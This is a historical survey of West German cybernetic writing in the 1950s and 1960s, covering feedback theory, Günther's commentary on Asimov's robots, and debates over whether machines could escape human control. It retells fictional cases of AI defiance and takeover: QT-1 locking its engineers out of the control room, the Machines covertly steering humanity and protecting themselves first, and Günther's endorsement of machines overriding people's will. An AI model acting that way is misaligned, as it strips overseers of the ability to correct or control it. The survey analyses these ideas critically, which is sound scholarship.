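# West German cybernetic writing on machines surpassing humans, 1950s and 1960s

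## Cybernetics in West Germany and the questions put to each text

In the 1950s and 1960s, several engineers and philosophers wrote for West German readers about machines that might think, become conscious, outdo people or escape human control. The main figures are Karl Steinbuch, a communications engineer in Karlsruhe, and Gotthard Günther, a German philosopher living in the United States. Both presented their work as cybernetics (Kybernetik), which uses one set of concepts to study control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in 1948, after the Greek word for steersman. The usual German word for the machines was Automat (automaton), meaning a machine that processes information and acts without a human operator.

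Segal (2001), in *Kybernetik in der DDR*, doubts that "discipline" is the right word for cybernetics and describes it as a general theory of regulation, control and communication, built on a mathematical concept of information. The historian Aumann (2007) explains in *Kybernetik als technisch bedingte Wissenschaft und als wissensbasierte Technologie* that a cyberneticist ignores what a system consists of and studies only how it handles signals and regulates itself. The cyberneticist can analyse an organism in these terms and then try to build what the analysis has found. Aumann adds that the West German institutions with "Kybernetik" in their names had rather little in common, so a reader can infer almost nothing from the word on a title page about what the author expected of machines.

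### The feedback loop

The central idea is the feedback loop, in which a system's output returns as input and corrects what the system does next. A thermostat is a simple example. Suppose someone sets it to 20 °C when the room is at 17 °C. The thermostat measures the room's temperature, compares it with the setting, and opens the radiator valve because of the three-degree difference. As the room warms, the difference shrinks, and at 20 °C the valve closes. If someone then opens a window, the temperature falls and the valve opens again, without anyone having had to foresee the open window.

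German engineers have a fixed vocabulary for these parts, which Kassung (2025), in *Von der Kybernetik zur KI*, a seminar plan from the Humboldt University in Berlin, still sets as the starting point for students. The 20 °C is the Sollwert (set value), the room temperature the Regelgröße (controlled quantity), the valve opening the Stellgröße (the quantity the device can change) and the open window a Störgröße (disturbance). If *w* is the set value and *x* the measured temperature, the deviation is

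*e* = *w* − *x*

and the device acts so as to push *e* towards zero. Because the correction works against the deviation, engineers speak of negative feedback. A timer that heats the room for an hour every morning has no such loop. No measurement of the room ever reaches it, and with the window open the room simply stays cold.

A person chooses the thermostat's 20 °C setting, since the device has no means of choosing it. The device works on the measured temperature, which is only a stand-in for the comfort of the people in the room. If the sensor hangs in a draught, the room will overheat, although every part works as its designer intended.

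The formula does not depend on valves or radiators, which made the idea attractive to biologists. Bissell (2017) recounts in *The Information Turn in Modelling People and Society* that German scientists had applied it to bodies long before anyone spoke of cybernetics. In 1877 the physiologist Eduard Pflüger argued that the excitation of the optic nerve must itself control the width of the pupil. Two years later Felix Lincke, a professor of mechanical engineering in Darmstadt, published a lecture comparing the body with an industrial regulator. Lincke held that people steer their actions by the difference between what they will and the reality they perceive, which is the *e* of the thermostat. Bissell warns against reading too much into such passages and notes that later cyberneticists, in Germany and elsewhere, knew little of this work.

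Cybernetic writers moved just as easily from bodies to whole societies. Seibel (2012) describes how they pictured the state, as a learning feedback system that keeps adapting its own structures to changing conditions in order to reach a set goal, even when the route is uncertain. Comparing a state to a thermostat is a stretch, particularly because people disagree about what the state's goal should be.

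### Hermann Schmidt and Norbert Wiener

In Germany, the physicist Hermann Schmidt (1894–1968) also developed a theory of control loops, independently of Wiener. Monoskop's encyclopedia entry *Hermann Schmidt* traces the theory to his work at the Berlin patent office, where from 1930 he had to judge the originality of inventions that were often hard to tell apart. He concluded that examiners needed a common language for sorting devices by function and application, which he called Allgemeine Regelungskunde, a general theory of regulation. He argued that negative feedback was universal, occurring in both mechanical and biological systems.

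Schmidt presented the theory in October 1940 at a conference of the Verein Deutscher Ingenieure (VDI), the German engineers' association, and in 1941 he privately published a memorandum calling for an institute. According to Bissell, his group's interests included flight control, ship stabilisation, blood pressure, posture and metabolism, as well as the economic, political and cultural effects of the new field. So people writing in German were already drawing conclusions about society from control engineering before Wiener published anything on cybernetics.

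Monoskop lists a second edition of Schmidt's memorandum in 1961 and a 1965 reprint of three of his older papers under a title about the anthropological significance of cybernetics. A later edition of his papers contains his review of a book by Wiener and a piece on Wiener's death. GWS's *Protokoll SynergyLab 08* (2026), the minutes of a talk that Peter Trawny gave to a German cybernetics society, presents Schmidt as a central figure of early German cybernetics who has since been largely forgotten.

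Wiener's books reached German readers in reverse order. *Cybernetics*, the technical work, came out in English in 1948, and *The Human Use of Human Beings*, written for a wider public, followed in 1950. The popular book appeared in German in 1952 as *Mensch und Menschmaschine* ("Man and Man-Machine"), while Bissell dates the translation of *Cybernetics* to 1963. For eleven years, readers without English had Wiener's book on society but not the mathematics behind it. Engineers could read the original, but for the general public cybernetics was a subject about human beings from the start, which probably helped philosophers and sociologists to join in so early. Schwarz (2015), comparing the debates in the two German states in *‚Werkzeuge der Geschichte‘*, finds that writers on automation returned to these two books repeatedly.

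Many people first heard of feedback in connection with automation. In July 1955 the news magazine *Der Spiegel* ran a long article on the "revolution of the robots". At the Social Democrats' 1956 congress, Carlo Schmid spoke of a second industrial revolution and its human, social and cultural problems. Conservative politicians rejected the phrase, as did several engineers in the VDI's journal the following year, one of whom found no feature of a revolution in automation. The dispute was about work, prosperity and who should steer the change, and hardly touched on disobedient machines.

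### Circles, a journal and a congress

In *Mode und Methode*, his 2009 history of West German cybernetics, Aumann names Stuttgart, Karlsruhe, Munich, Berlin and a Max Planck Institute as centres of the field. The philosopher Max Bense had a circle at the technical university in Stuttgart that was interested in applying information theory to language and art. The mathematician and philosopher Helmar Frank took his doctorate there in 1959 with a thesis on "information aesthetics", which treated the enjoyment of art as a process of communication and tested the method on mime. According to Aumann, this was the first time anyone in West Germany had applied cybernetic methods to a subject in the humanities.

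Frank then worked as Steinbuch's assistant at the technical university in Karlsruhe from 1961 to 1963, before founding an institute for cybernetics at the teacher training college in Berlin, where his group studied classroom learning and developed teaching machines. Karlsruhe was the engineers' centre, and in July 1960 Steinbuch held a first internal colloquium there on his learning matrix, an electrical circuit that learns to link sets of features with meanings. He admitted only his own staff and a few people from IBM and Standard Elektrik Lorenz. One participant, the communications engineer Hans Marko, became head of an institute in Munich in 1962. Further meetings followed every few months, but Aumann reports that the participants avoided working with outside groups because the firms wanted patents and a head start. Later in the decade the defence ministry paid for much of the Karlsruhe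 institute's research, and secrecy grew. The public therefore depended largely on Steinbuch's writing for general readers to learn what the Karlsruhe engineers thought about machines.

Work on cybernetics also circulated more openly, in a journal and at congresses. The journal *Kybernetik* began in 1961, and Steinbuch described the learning matrix in its first volume. In 1963 the Deutsche Arbeitsgemeinschaft Kybernetik, an association of cybernetics researchers, held its first congress in Karlsruhe. Steinbuch co-edited the proceedings, which were published in Munich and Vienna in 1964 and include two papers on learning matrices. The association's successor, the Deutsche Gesellschaft für Kybernetik, met in Munich in 1968 and in Berlin in 1970.

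Biologists in West German cybernetics did not always share the engineers' hopes. Bernhard Hassenstein, who studied animal behaviour, granted that the learning matrix contained a new idea but denied that anyone could model intelligence with it. He remained opposed to artificial intelligence because, he argued, engineers had ignored how behavioural biology defines intelligence.

The label "West German" fits the readers of these writings better than the writers, some of whom lived abroad. Heinz Zemanek, a computer pioneer who later assessed Steinbuch's achievements, worked in Vienna. Günther lived in the United States but wrote for West German publishers and magazines, and West German readers quickly took up his ideas. In 1960 he published an essay in the monthly *Merkur*, and in 1961 the sociologist Helmut Schelsky drew on it in a much-discussed lecture on "man in scientific civilisation".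 According to Schwarz, Schelsky concluded that the state would come to function like a machine and that democracy would become an illusion, since technical necessity would determine what voters used to decide. His forecast about technology is gloomy, but it includes no machine that outthinks people or refuses orders.

### The East German comparison

In East Germany the fate of cybernetics depended on the ruling party. In 1953 an engineering magazine printed an article calling it an American pseudoscience. The tone softened after Stalin's death, and in the 1960s the philosopher Georg Klaus promoted cybernetics as a way to reform the planned economy through self-regulation. The party leader Walter Ulbricht spoke of the economy's "self-regulation" in 1964. Other economists instead wanted computers to make central planning work at last. The reforms ended when the leadership changed in the early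 1970s, and official interest in cybernetics faded with them. Schwarz compares the East German party's fear for its claim to lead with Western critics' fear that technocracy would deprive democracy of its legitimacy.

Few ideas passed freely between East and West Germany. At a 1962 conference in East Berlin, colleagues asked one of Steinbuch's staff about the learning matrix, and he said he could tell them only what was already in print. Steinbuch asked a patent lawyer to look into his rights in case East German engineers used the matrix.

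### Four questions about superior machines

Writers of the period moved easily between largely unrelated claims. An author may predict a machine that translates better than a translator, one cleverer than any human being, or one that nobody can switch off, and readers tend to treat these as the same prediction. We ask four questions of each text to separate these claims.

1. Does the author expect machines to beat humans at particular tasks?
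2. Does the author expect machines to exceed human intelligence in general?
3. Does the author expect machines to act outside their makers' control?
4. Does the author expect machines to do harm because their goals differ from what people want?

An adding machine is enough to answer yes to whether machines can surpass humans at particular tasks. General superiority is a far bigger claim, since it leaves people with no kind of thinking at which they stay ahead. The third question, about control, is whether the makers can still stop the machine, correct it or give it another task. A machine that finds a solution its designer never thought of can still be under control in this sense. Control also has a separate technical sense in cybernetics, where it means holding a quantity such as room temperature at its set value.

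The question about goals is the narrowest of the four. It covers only machines that work properly towards something people did not want, a worry that Wiener pressed in his later writings. This rules out machines with broken parts. It also rules out lost jobs and a dictator's use of computers to spy on citizens, because in both cases the machine does what its owner wants. The thermostat in the draught is a harmless example. It shows that the problem can arise without intelligence, and without any loss of control, since the occupants can turn the dial down whenever they like.

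A hypothetical magazine article, published by an engineer in 1962, illustrates how the answers can split. He predicts that by the end of the century automata will diagnose illnesses and translate novels better than specialists do, and that some decades later no human will match them at any intellectual work. He finds this no more alarming than the crane, which has been stronger than any docker for a hundred years and is still under its operator's control. In his view, people will set the goals, automata will find the means, and an engineer will always be able to cut the power. He expects any harm to come from governments that misuse the machines.

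This engineer answers yes on particular tasks and general intelligence. He answers no on control, because he says outright that people will keep the switch, and no on goals, because he traces all harm to human misuse. In the article, his sentence about no human matching the automata is a promise, though it sounds like an early warning when quoted alone. Many people today would think him badly wrong about the switch, but that objection to his argument doesn't mean he predicted uncontrolled machines.

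If he had stopped after the prediction and never mentioned the crane or the switch, the entry for control and goals would be "silent" rather than "no". The two entries are separate because readers can test an author's dismissal of the danger against his reasons, while an author who never raises the danger may not have thought of it.

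## Günther's 1952 commentary on Asimov's robots

Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) collects nine stories about robots with built-in laws of conduct. The 1952 German edition, *Ich, der Robot*, includes a long afterword by its editor, Günther, titled *Die "zweite" Maschine* ("The 'Second' Machine"). Günther uses the stories to ask whether anyone could build a conscious machine. He thinks it is possible in principle, but that nobody will ever build a machine conscious of itself. He discusses Asimov's plots only in the last few pages, and he bases most of his judgments of them on this theory.

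### From the tool to the second machine

Günther argues that a chimpanzee fetching a banana with a stick only lengthens its arm, while a person levering up a boulder with a bar does something different. The person must place the bar so that one side is longer than the other, which turns a long, easy push into a short, strong one. Some of the person's intelligence now works outside the body, in the ratio between the two lengths. Günther takes from the anthropologist Arnold Gehlen the idea that making a tool for a distant purpose distinguishes human action.

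Over time, tools became less dependent on both nature and their makers. Wood and bone grow in nature, but steel and fibreglass skis have to be made. A lever needs an arm to press it down, whereas a stream can turn a mill wheel without one. Günther defines a machine as a tool that has become autonomous within certain limits, and he finds this change reflected in ordinary German. People handle a tool and operate a machine, but they only occasionally maintain a thermostat, because it directs its own work.

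Günther calls all these devices classical, or Archimedean, machines. They rest on the principle of the lever and work by moving parts, so a Rolls-Royce is the same kind of machine as a tree trunk used as a roller. Their model is the human arm. The electrical transformer, made of two coils of wire and a piece of iron, has no moving parts in the usual sense, and he takes it as an early sign of a second type, the "trans-classical" machine. The model for this second type is the brain, and people will expect information from it instead of work.

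Günther uses the example of a car driver to explain what he means by information. Under the traffic code, a driver should go on green, but this driver brakes because the junction is still full of cars when the light changes. The code does not cover this situation, so the driver has to produce the missing information from the rule and the scene. The calculators of 1952, even the most complicated, only transform information that people have given them, so Günther refuses to count them as second machines. He holds that producing information presupposes consciousness, and that a true second machine would therefore have to be what he calls, in English, a "mechanical brain".

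Günther makes this last step quickly, though everything later depends on it. He mentions American traffic signals that change according to which street has more cars waiting. He classes them as ordinary automatic machines, although they also respond to a scene that nobody described to them in advance. He gives no measure by which the driver's braking creates information and the signal's switching does not. Without one, it is hard to see why a machine that steers other machines has to be conscious.

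Günther also wants such a machine for a reason that has little to do with its usefulness. He thinks people understand only what they make. They understand how they walk once they understand joints and levers, and they will understand consciousness only by reproducing it in a technical process, not through introspection. He expects this to take a very long time and to succeed only in part.

### Consciousness without a self

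The theory rests on a distinction between consciousness of objects and self-consciousness, in which a mind also refers back to its own activity. Günther points to people waking from chloroform, who begin to perceive things before they have any sense of being the perceiver. He thinks a newborn is conscious without being self-conscious, and that an animal presumably stays that way for life. If living things can be conscious without an "I", he sees no reason in principle why a machine could not be too.

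Many of the functions a robot would need already existed in 1952. Günther lists memory, a capacity to learn, simple decisions and the recognition of shapes, and he mentions a machine by Theodore Kalin and William Burkhart, no larger than a television set, that checked whether conclusions follow from given statements. But he does not think that adding more such functions would produce consciousness. He compares such a machine to the Trojan horse in Plato's *Theaetetus*, which remained a wooden horse even with Greek heroes and all their faculties inside it. The functions would have to work as a unit, under the control of something outside that unit. His scheme therefore has three parts.

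- **The mechanisms (system I)** perceive, count and remember. They process what arrives from the outside world and store it.
- **Classical logic (system II)** refers all these data to one and the same object. A mind might possess every possible perception and memory of a crocodile and still have no concept of the animal until it has ordered them under a single identity, "crocodile".
- **The control system (system III)** follows a many-valued logic, one with more truth values than true and false. It governs the relation between the mechanisms and classical logic.

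The three work together through feedback. The mechanisms and classical logic jointly produce information and pass it up to the control system. Because the control system follows different logical laws, it alters the information, much as tinted glasses alter a view, and sends it back down as a steering impulse. According to Günther, consciousness arises in an intermediate zone between the mechanisms and classical logic, where the returning information meets the original. He calls this process reflection because the information comes to refer to itself.

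Günther gave American readers a simpler version in *Can Mechanical Brains*, published in the science-fiction magazine *Startling Stories* in 1953. *Can Mechanical Brains* follows the message "a rose" from the eye to a kind of screen in the brain, then to a deeper part of the brain, from which it returns as "I see a rose". Memory still holds the original message, and the brain tries to match the two word for word but fails because "I see" is left over. Günther locates consciousness in this mismatch. The example is clearer than anything in the German afterword, but it is awkward for him because the returning message contains the word "I", which he wants to keep out of the robot's language altogether.

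Günther's engineering vocabulary also makes his scheme sound closer to a design than it is. He uses "feedback" more loosely than the term is used for a thermostat. His loop returns a reinterpretation, and it has no set value and no deviation to correct. He says that fragments of many-valued logics exist, but he never writes down the one that would do the reinterpreting. He went on working on such a logic for years.

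Günther argues only briefly that the scheme would really produce consciousness. He writes that there is no known case in science in which all the conditions for an event hold and the event fails to occur. That may be so, but the dispute is about whether his scheme includes all the conditions for consciousness. A reader who thinks that consciousness also requires a living body, or feelings, will say that Günther has left something out, and he offers no experiment that would decide the question.

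A robot of this kind would think about the outside world and could handle difficult problems in calculus, but its awareness would resemble that of an animal or a newborn child. It would know nothing of its own mechanisms or the logic that unites them, so it could never write a book about its own thinking. Günther calls it a hundred-per-cent extrovert. To the extent that it has an "I", that "I" lies in the engineer who designed it, and the two form a single logical system even though they are physically separate.

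### Why no robot could have an "I"

Günther thinks he can prove that the robot will never get further than this. His proof uses logicians' distinction between an object language, which people talk about, and a metalanguage, which they use to talk about it. In a Latin grammar written for English pupils, Latin is the object language and English the metalanguage. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* explains, logicians used the metalanguage mainly to make precise what they were saying about the object language.

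Günther counts mathematics and logic as languages too, and reasons as follows.

1. An engineer who designs a robot brain must describe it in a language that is a metalanguage for the one in which the robot thinks.
2. A language in which "I", "you" and "self" are logically relevant terms is of the highest possible order, so no metalanguage exists above it.
3. An engineer who gave the robot such a language would have none left in which to design it.
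4. An engineer who keeps that language for the design can give the robot only a lower one, without these words.
5. A brain that cannot form the concept of self-consciousness has no self-consciousness.

Günther relies on the Polish logician Alfred Tarski for the idea of a highest language. Tarski's study of the concept of truth in formalised languages appeared in German in 1935. It sorts the variables of a language into semantic categories, which resemble parts of speech. Two expressions belong to the same category if one can replace the other in a sentence pattern without turning it into nonsense. Each category has an order. Names of individuals, such as "Socrates", have order 1, names of classes of individuals, such as "the Athenians", have order 2, and names of classes of such classes, such as "the Greek peoples", have order 3. Tarski uses these orders to distinguish four kinds of language,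 and *Carnap's Contribution to Tarski's Truth* (Gruber 2015) lists his examples.

| Variables in the language | Example |
|---|---|
| All belong to one category | Calculus of classes |
| Several categories, but finitely many | Logic of two-termed relations |
| Infinitely many categories, with a fixed upper limit on their order | Logic of many-termed relations |
| Arbitrarily high order | General theory of classes |

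Günther uses this table to rank kinds of minds. The calculators of his day follow the simplest kind of logic, which describes how lifeless objects relate to one another, and he calls them as dead as a stone. Consciousness of objects needs a language with infinitely many categories and an upper limit, in which an engineer can define it using terms such as matter, energy and information. Everyday languages that contain "I" are among those of unlimited order. People can talk about everything in such a "universal language", but they must accept paradoxes, and he says nobody can build a paradox as a technical object.

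### Testing the argument

Tarski's work, which Günther cites for the claim that nothing stands above the universal language, contradicts that claim. Tarski at first concluded that nobody could define truth in the metalanguage for languages of unlimited order. But these languages still had a metalanguage, in which he could name their expressions, describe their grammar and use "true" as an undefined basic term with its own axioms.

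In a postscript to the 1935 edition, Tarski withdraws the limit. He now admits expressions of infinite order, which he numbers with the ordinals that come after all the natural numbers (ω, ω+1, ω+2 and so on). The general theory of classes, his example of unlimited order, now has order ω, and a metalanguage of order ω+1 is enough to define truth for it. The same step works for ω+1 and every order after it. Günther is right that a metalanguage must stand higher than the language whose truth it defines, but there is no highest order, so a designer could always move to a higher one.

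Gruber traces the original negative result to Tarski's commitment to a theory of types that had no expressions of infinite order, and notes that scholars still dispute how to read the postscript. In this dispute, *Tarski's Recantation* argues that the postscript marks a deeper change, in which Tarski abandoned a universalism he had inherited from the founders of modern logic. Günther's argument depends on that universalism. He cites a page from the main text and shows no sign of having taken in the postscript some fifty pages later.

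Tarski gives Günther little help even if Günther answers that he means everyday speech rather than a formal system. Tarski's four kinds classify the variables of formalised languages, and the word "I" has no role in them. He thought that applying the concept of truth to everyday language under normal logic inevitably leads to contradictions. Anyone who wanted to treat everyday language exactly would have to split it into a series of ever richer languages with no highest member, each with the next as its metalanguage.

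Even if there were a highest language, it would not follow that an engineer must use a higher language than the robot's to build the robot. Describing how a mechanism works differs from defining what its signs mean. The rules for forming sentences and checking proofs in set theory fit on a few pages, and a mathematician can state them using little more than elementary arithmetic. A machine that follows these rules will print theorems about infinite sets that elementary arithmetic cannot express, so the machine's language is much richer than the one its designer needed.

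Günther would presumably reply that such a machine only manipulates signs, since he requires that the robot know what "I" means. This objection is serious, but it would shift the disagreement to what it takes to understand a word, which the ranking of languages could not resolve.

The remark about paradoxes is even weaker. In an electric bell, current pulls the hammer away from a contact and breaks the circuit, which lets the hammer fall back and close it again. A description of the circuit as closed exactly when it is open contradicts itself, but that doesn't stop the bell from ringing.

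Learning raises a different difficulty for Günther's proof, which concerns what an engineer can write into a design, because he expects mechanical brains to learn. He reports with approval that John R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories had shown that thinking requires a random element, slow learning and the ability to forget or ignore what one has learned. He also compares the robot's consciousness to that of a newborn child, and children come to say "I" without anyone designing them to. If a robot began at the same point and could change through experience, the absence of "I" from its design would not prove that it could never learn to say it.

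Günther can avoid this problem because he believes that a human's soul is within the person from the start, while a robot's is outside it, in its designer. But that belief is metaphysical, and the proof was supposed to work without metaphysical beliefs.

In support of the proof, Günther adds that if robot and engineer spoke the same language, creator and creature would be intellectual equals, and "this is absurd". He does not explain why. Two people can share a language without being equally clever, so equality does not follow. Calling it absurd also assumes what he ought to prove, since whether engineers could one day build their equals is the question in dispute. His claim reads like a theological intuition about makers and what they make, and without the logical ladder the whole argument rests on it.

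A year later Günther sounded less certain. In the American article he concedes that his theory of consciousness, in its present form, does not extend to self-consciousness. He asks permission "to voice an opinion" that nobody will ever reproduce self-consciousness in full, though perhaps some isolated fractions of it. He also writes that a conscious mechanical brain would fall into the same logical traps as people do. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that paradoxes and machinery exclude each other.

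### Asimov's laws

Asimov's robots obey three built-in laws. They may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. They must obey human orders unless doing so would break the first law. They must protect themselves unless doing so would break either of the first two laws.

Günther considers Asimov's robots too clever for any science foreseeable at the time. To do what they do, they would need three feedback loops, running through a three-valued, a four-valued and a five-valued logic. No human brain can imagine what one might think with four or five truth values. Logicians can write formulas for such logics, but nobody knows what the formulas mean.

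Günther regards this as unimportant, because Asimov's real subject already arises with the simpler brain that Günther thinks possible. He writes that a conscious machine needs a moral code and that engineers cannot even build it without one, because thinking presupposes spontaneity and spontaneity needs ethical guidelines. Building ethics into a machine then causes "all sorts of difficulties", for which he refers readers to the stories.

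One of these, "Runaround", shows what he has in mind. Two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, without which they will die. They give the order casually, and because Speedy is expensive, its makers have strengthened its drive to protect itself. There is danger near the selenium pool. At a certain distance from the pool, the order and the drive to protect itself balance, so Speedy runs in circles at that distance without fetching anything, even though no part of it is broken.

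Günther deserves credit for seeing that a code of conduct is part of the engineering and that it brings problems of its own, but he proves neither point. He does not explain why a spontaneous machine could not run without guidelines and behave badly. He also does not analyse any of the difficulties, which he seems to find mainly entertaining.

### QT-1 and the "initial contact"

The story "Reason" takes place on a space station that sends a beam of solar energy to Earth. Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, have assembled a robot, QT-1, to run the station, but QT-1 does not believe that they made it. It reasons that such feeble creatures could not have produced a being superior to themselves, and concludes that the station's energy converter, which it calls the Master, created them all. When the engineers assemble another robot in front of it, QT-1 replies that they have only put together ready-made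 parts. It wins over the station's other robots and bars the two men from the control room. When a storm threatens to push the beam off course and devastate part of the Earth, QT-1 holds the beam perfectly steady because it believes that the Master wants the dials that way. The engineers let it keep its religion.

Günther declares this technically impossible. In his theory, a mechanical brain must process certain "metaphysical" data before it can think: that an engineer made it and set it going, and how he did both. He calls this the "initial contact" (*Initialkontakt*). Since the robot's thinking is only borrowed from its designer, it could not produce a train of thought that denied the designer, because this would contradict the information that makes its thinking possible.

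As it stands, this does not follow, because a person can own a birth certificate and still come to believe that it is a forgery. Günther must also assume that a mechanical brain cannot hold a belief that conflicts with its stored data. He makes that assumption in *Kommentar zu "Wing 4" von Jack Williamson*, a companion commentary dated September 1951 on another American robot story that he edited for German readers. He holds there that engineers can and must build a mechanical brain so that it breaks down completely rather than accept a contradiction.

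However, even a brain without contradictions might reason like QT-1. The robot in the story has heard the true account of its origin and has an explanation for everything the engineers show it. To prevent this, the designer would have to make the robot unable to doubt the stored account, but then it could not doubt a false entry either. A robot could also accept every detail of its construction and still disobey, for example by locking the control room.

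### Machines in charge of history

In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story of the collection, four great computers called the Machines run the economy of a united world in the 2050s. Small faults appear, such as a surplus of steel in one place and a delayed canal in another. The head of the world government suspects sabotage by a movement hostile to the Machines and consults the robot psychologist Susan Calvin. She explains that the Machines have allowed for disobedience and are causing the faults on purpose, to deprive their opponents of posts and influence without harming them further. The Machines now apply the ban on harm to humanity as a whole, and since they judge themselves necessary to its welfare, they protect themselves first. People no longer decide their own future, and Asimov leaves open whether this is terrible or wonderful.

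This is the only story to which Günther objects as both scientist and philosopher. He writes that a European trained in historical thought will smile at this "utopian" prospect, because the last conflicts of human history lie too deep ever to appear on the level at which machines exist. He thinks an American would come up with it because Americans feel that world history so far has been the affair of the Eastern Hemisphere and does not really concern them. In his view, they therefore treat history as a technical problem, like a factory manager who wants to improve production.

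Günther is diagnosing Americans here and hardly making an argument about machines. To hold power in the story, the Machines need to run the steel supply and have a population that would suffer if they stopped. They do not need to understand the deepest human conflicts. People gave them this power by handing over one economic decision after another because the results were good, which Günther does not discuss.

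Günther's smile is all the more surprising because he defends machine rule in his commentary on Jack Williamson, whose novel *The Humanoids* came out in German as *Wing 4* in the same year. In the novel, a vast mechanical brain governs through robots that serve people according to reason and ignore their whims. A scientist called Forester tries to add a clause to the brain's basic directive forbidding the robots to restrain any man against his will. Günther sides against Forester, comparing him to a merchant who buys a calculating machine but does all his sums in his head because he does not trust it.

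The reasoning is that only the logical functions of a mind can become mechanical. A mechanical brain has no will, so it cannot lie, and people may trust its thinking unconditionally. Where it has established the truth, they have a duty to give up the right to be wrong. Günther finds in the novel the answer that totalitarian states go astray because they let a dictator or a party determine what is true. He does not consider that a machine could reason flawlessly from a badly written directive. It is also unclear why a brain without a will should need the moral code he demands in the Asimov afterword.

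### Günther's answers to the four questions

Günther thought machines could surpass humans at particular tasks. The Williamson commentary includes a Lewis Carroll puzzle with ten premises about cats, kangaroos and the moon, which hardly anyone can solve without pencil and paper. Günther says the machine is superior to the human mind, without qualification, at such puzzles. He also reports that engineers could already build a robot that beat most chess players, although its brain would be as large as the Empire State Building. In *The Soul of a Robot* (1955), he told a professor's wife that her husband's skill in teaching calculus would be far easier to imitate than a servant's brain.

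The afterword effectively rules out general intelligence in machines, since Günther reserves creative work for self-consciousness, which in his view no machine can have. His commentary on Williamson goes further and describes a brain superior to people in practically everything except creative vision.

Günther also rejects the idea that Asimov's robots could escape human control, dismissing both plots in which they stop taking orders. He cites the initial contact and the depth of human history, but neither is a strong reason. In the Williamson commentary, however, he accepts machines that individuals can neither command nor correct, and calls the novel's extrapolation compelling in its main features. He comes close to forecasting machines beyond human control, but he welcomes the prospect and gives no warning. In 1953 he even made autonomy a condition of consciousness, so that a conscious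 machine would have to operate itself, but he did not discuss who could switch it off.

Günther's views on goals are the hardest to classify. In the afterword he does not discuss harm, although he remarks that a built-in moral code leads to difficulties, which are a possible source of it. In the commentary on Williamson he definitely rejects the possibility of harm, holding that if a person's wishes conflict with what the machine has worked out, the person is wrong.

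## The public dispute over whether automatic machines could slip from human control

Günther used a theory of consciousness to dismiss Asimov's disobedient robots. Other West German writers of the 1950s and early 1960s started from existing machines, such as computers, automatic factories and the American air-defence system. They argued in magazines and engineering journals and before learned academies, and they often meant quite different things by losing control.

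### Baranowsky and the machine without a conscience

Wolfgang Baranowsky's essay *Der Mensch und die kybernetische Maschine (I)* ("Man and the Cybernetic Machine"), published in the political monthly *Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik* in 1963, asked whether people might lose their mastery over the robot. The publication date fits Baranowsky's description of cybernetics as fourteen years old, since he dates Wiener's founding book to 1949, a year too late. The next article also refers back to the fourth issue of 1963.

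Baranowsky considers the machine superior to the human brain in many respects, because its memory can hold the knowledge of any number of people, nothing distracts it, and it is almost infallible if people have prepared it properly. He mentions planners who use such machines to play through ten thousand variants of an international crisis to find the best foreign policy.

Baranowsky begins his argument about control with the claim that a program contains the task and the relevant facts, but not the route to the solution. Scientists often do not know the intermediate steps, so they have to let the machine decide at each fork. The machine records its experience, for example on a magnetic drum, and uses the record when a comparable situation comes up.

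Baranowsky translates the Greek word behind "cybernetics" as "pilot" rather than "helmsman". Unlike a helmsman, who steers as he is told, a pilot has wide discretion in how to carry out the captain's commission, and Baranowsky puts the machine in the pilot's position. He writes that the machine's independence can only mean "emancipation from the program", which leads him to ask whether people could lose control.

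"Emancipation" is too strong a word for what Baranowsky describes. The machine chooses how to reach a goal that people have set, as a pilot chooses the channel to a harbour the captain named. Later in the essay, Baranowsky takes back much of the claim, saying that people can free themselves from their experience and learning just as little, or just as much, as the machine can from its program. But the machine's discretion still matters for control, because people who don't understand its options can't tell a good choice from a bad one until a bad one does damage.

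Baranowsky's main example is American air defence. As he describes it, an electronic brain checks radar reports of supposed attackers, weighs the military risk, and if necessary puts the nuclear defences on alert and notifies the president. People still formally decide on war, but he thinks the actual decision has passed to the machine. He doesn't explain how, but presumably a president with a few minutes to act knows little beyond what the machine has reported.

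Baranowsky calls this machine free of conscience because, in his view, it lacks and always will lack awareness of itself and of its place in the world and in society, not because it is malicious. Without this awareness, he argues, nothing can feel that it ought to do one thing and not another, so it cannot form values or make moral judgements. He accuses people of showing their own lack of conscience when they left such a decision to a device that cannot have one.

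He nevertheless answers that even with Einstein's creative powers, the machine would remain a slave as long as moral conviction governs cleverness. Robots could seize power only if people lost their sense of good and evil. He adds that people have more freedom than the machine, which can carry logic to excess but never has an idea. It might find a solution that no scientist had thought of, but in the middle of an astronomical calculation it would never think of slowing down the second movement of a violin sonata.

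A machine's lack of a conscience does not justify the reassurance, because a machine that cannot feel obligations will not feel obliged to obey either. Baranowsky can fairly conclude that a machine without a self will not crave power, but in his own example no machine had to seize it. People handed the decision to a machine with no self or imagination because it was fast.

Baranowsky also quotes a sharper warning from Wiener, who holds that people want their mechanical slave to be both clever and obedient, but that these demands contradict each other, so fully achieving one means missing the other. Baranowsky also reports Wiener's fear that people might end up like Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to fetch water and cannot remember the command that stops it, so the broom floods the house by doing exactly what he told it to do.

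This comes close to the worry about machines whose goals differ from what people want. But Baranowsky says only that Wiener had more in mind than faulty results, then turns to the relation between mind and body. He never explains why cleverness should undermine obedience. One possible reason is that a clever servant departs from an order when following it literally would defeat its purpose, and will sometimes misjudge that purpose.

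Baranowsky expects machines to beat people at many tasks but not in general, because machines have no ideas. He treats whether people could lose control of them as a real question, then conditionally rejects the possibility. The worry about goals appears only in his quotations from Wiener.

### Bense on computers and the atomic bomb

Just after asking about control, Baranowsky quotes Max Bense, the Stuttgart philosopher who wanted to apply information theory to art. Bense considered the construction of the great mathematical machines, not the invention of the atomic bomb, the decisive technical event of the age. He said people sometimes called them thinking machines, perhaps with some exaggeration. In his view, they had brought technology deeper into social and intellectual life than before and begun a new stage of technical civilisation.

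Bense is ranking the two inventions by how deeply they reach into life, not by how dangerous they are, though the comparison sounds like a warning, particularly under Baranowsky's heading about a perfected lack of conscience. The bomb can end a society, but the computer reaches deeper because it changes how people think and work. A reader could agree with all of this and welcome the change. In the quoted sentences, Bense does not predict that the machines will outthink people or stop obeying them.

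### Anders and Gehlen on people and their technology

The philosopher Günther Anders (1956), in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Man"), was far gloomier than Bense. He argued that people can no longer keep up with what they make, but he did not expect machines to rebel. According to Against the Current (2026), Christopher John Müller's recent English translation of the book should bring Anders a much wider audience.

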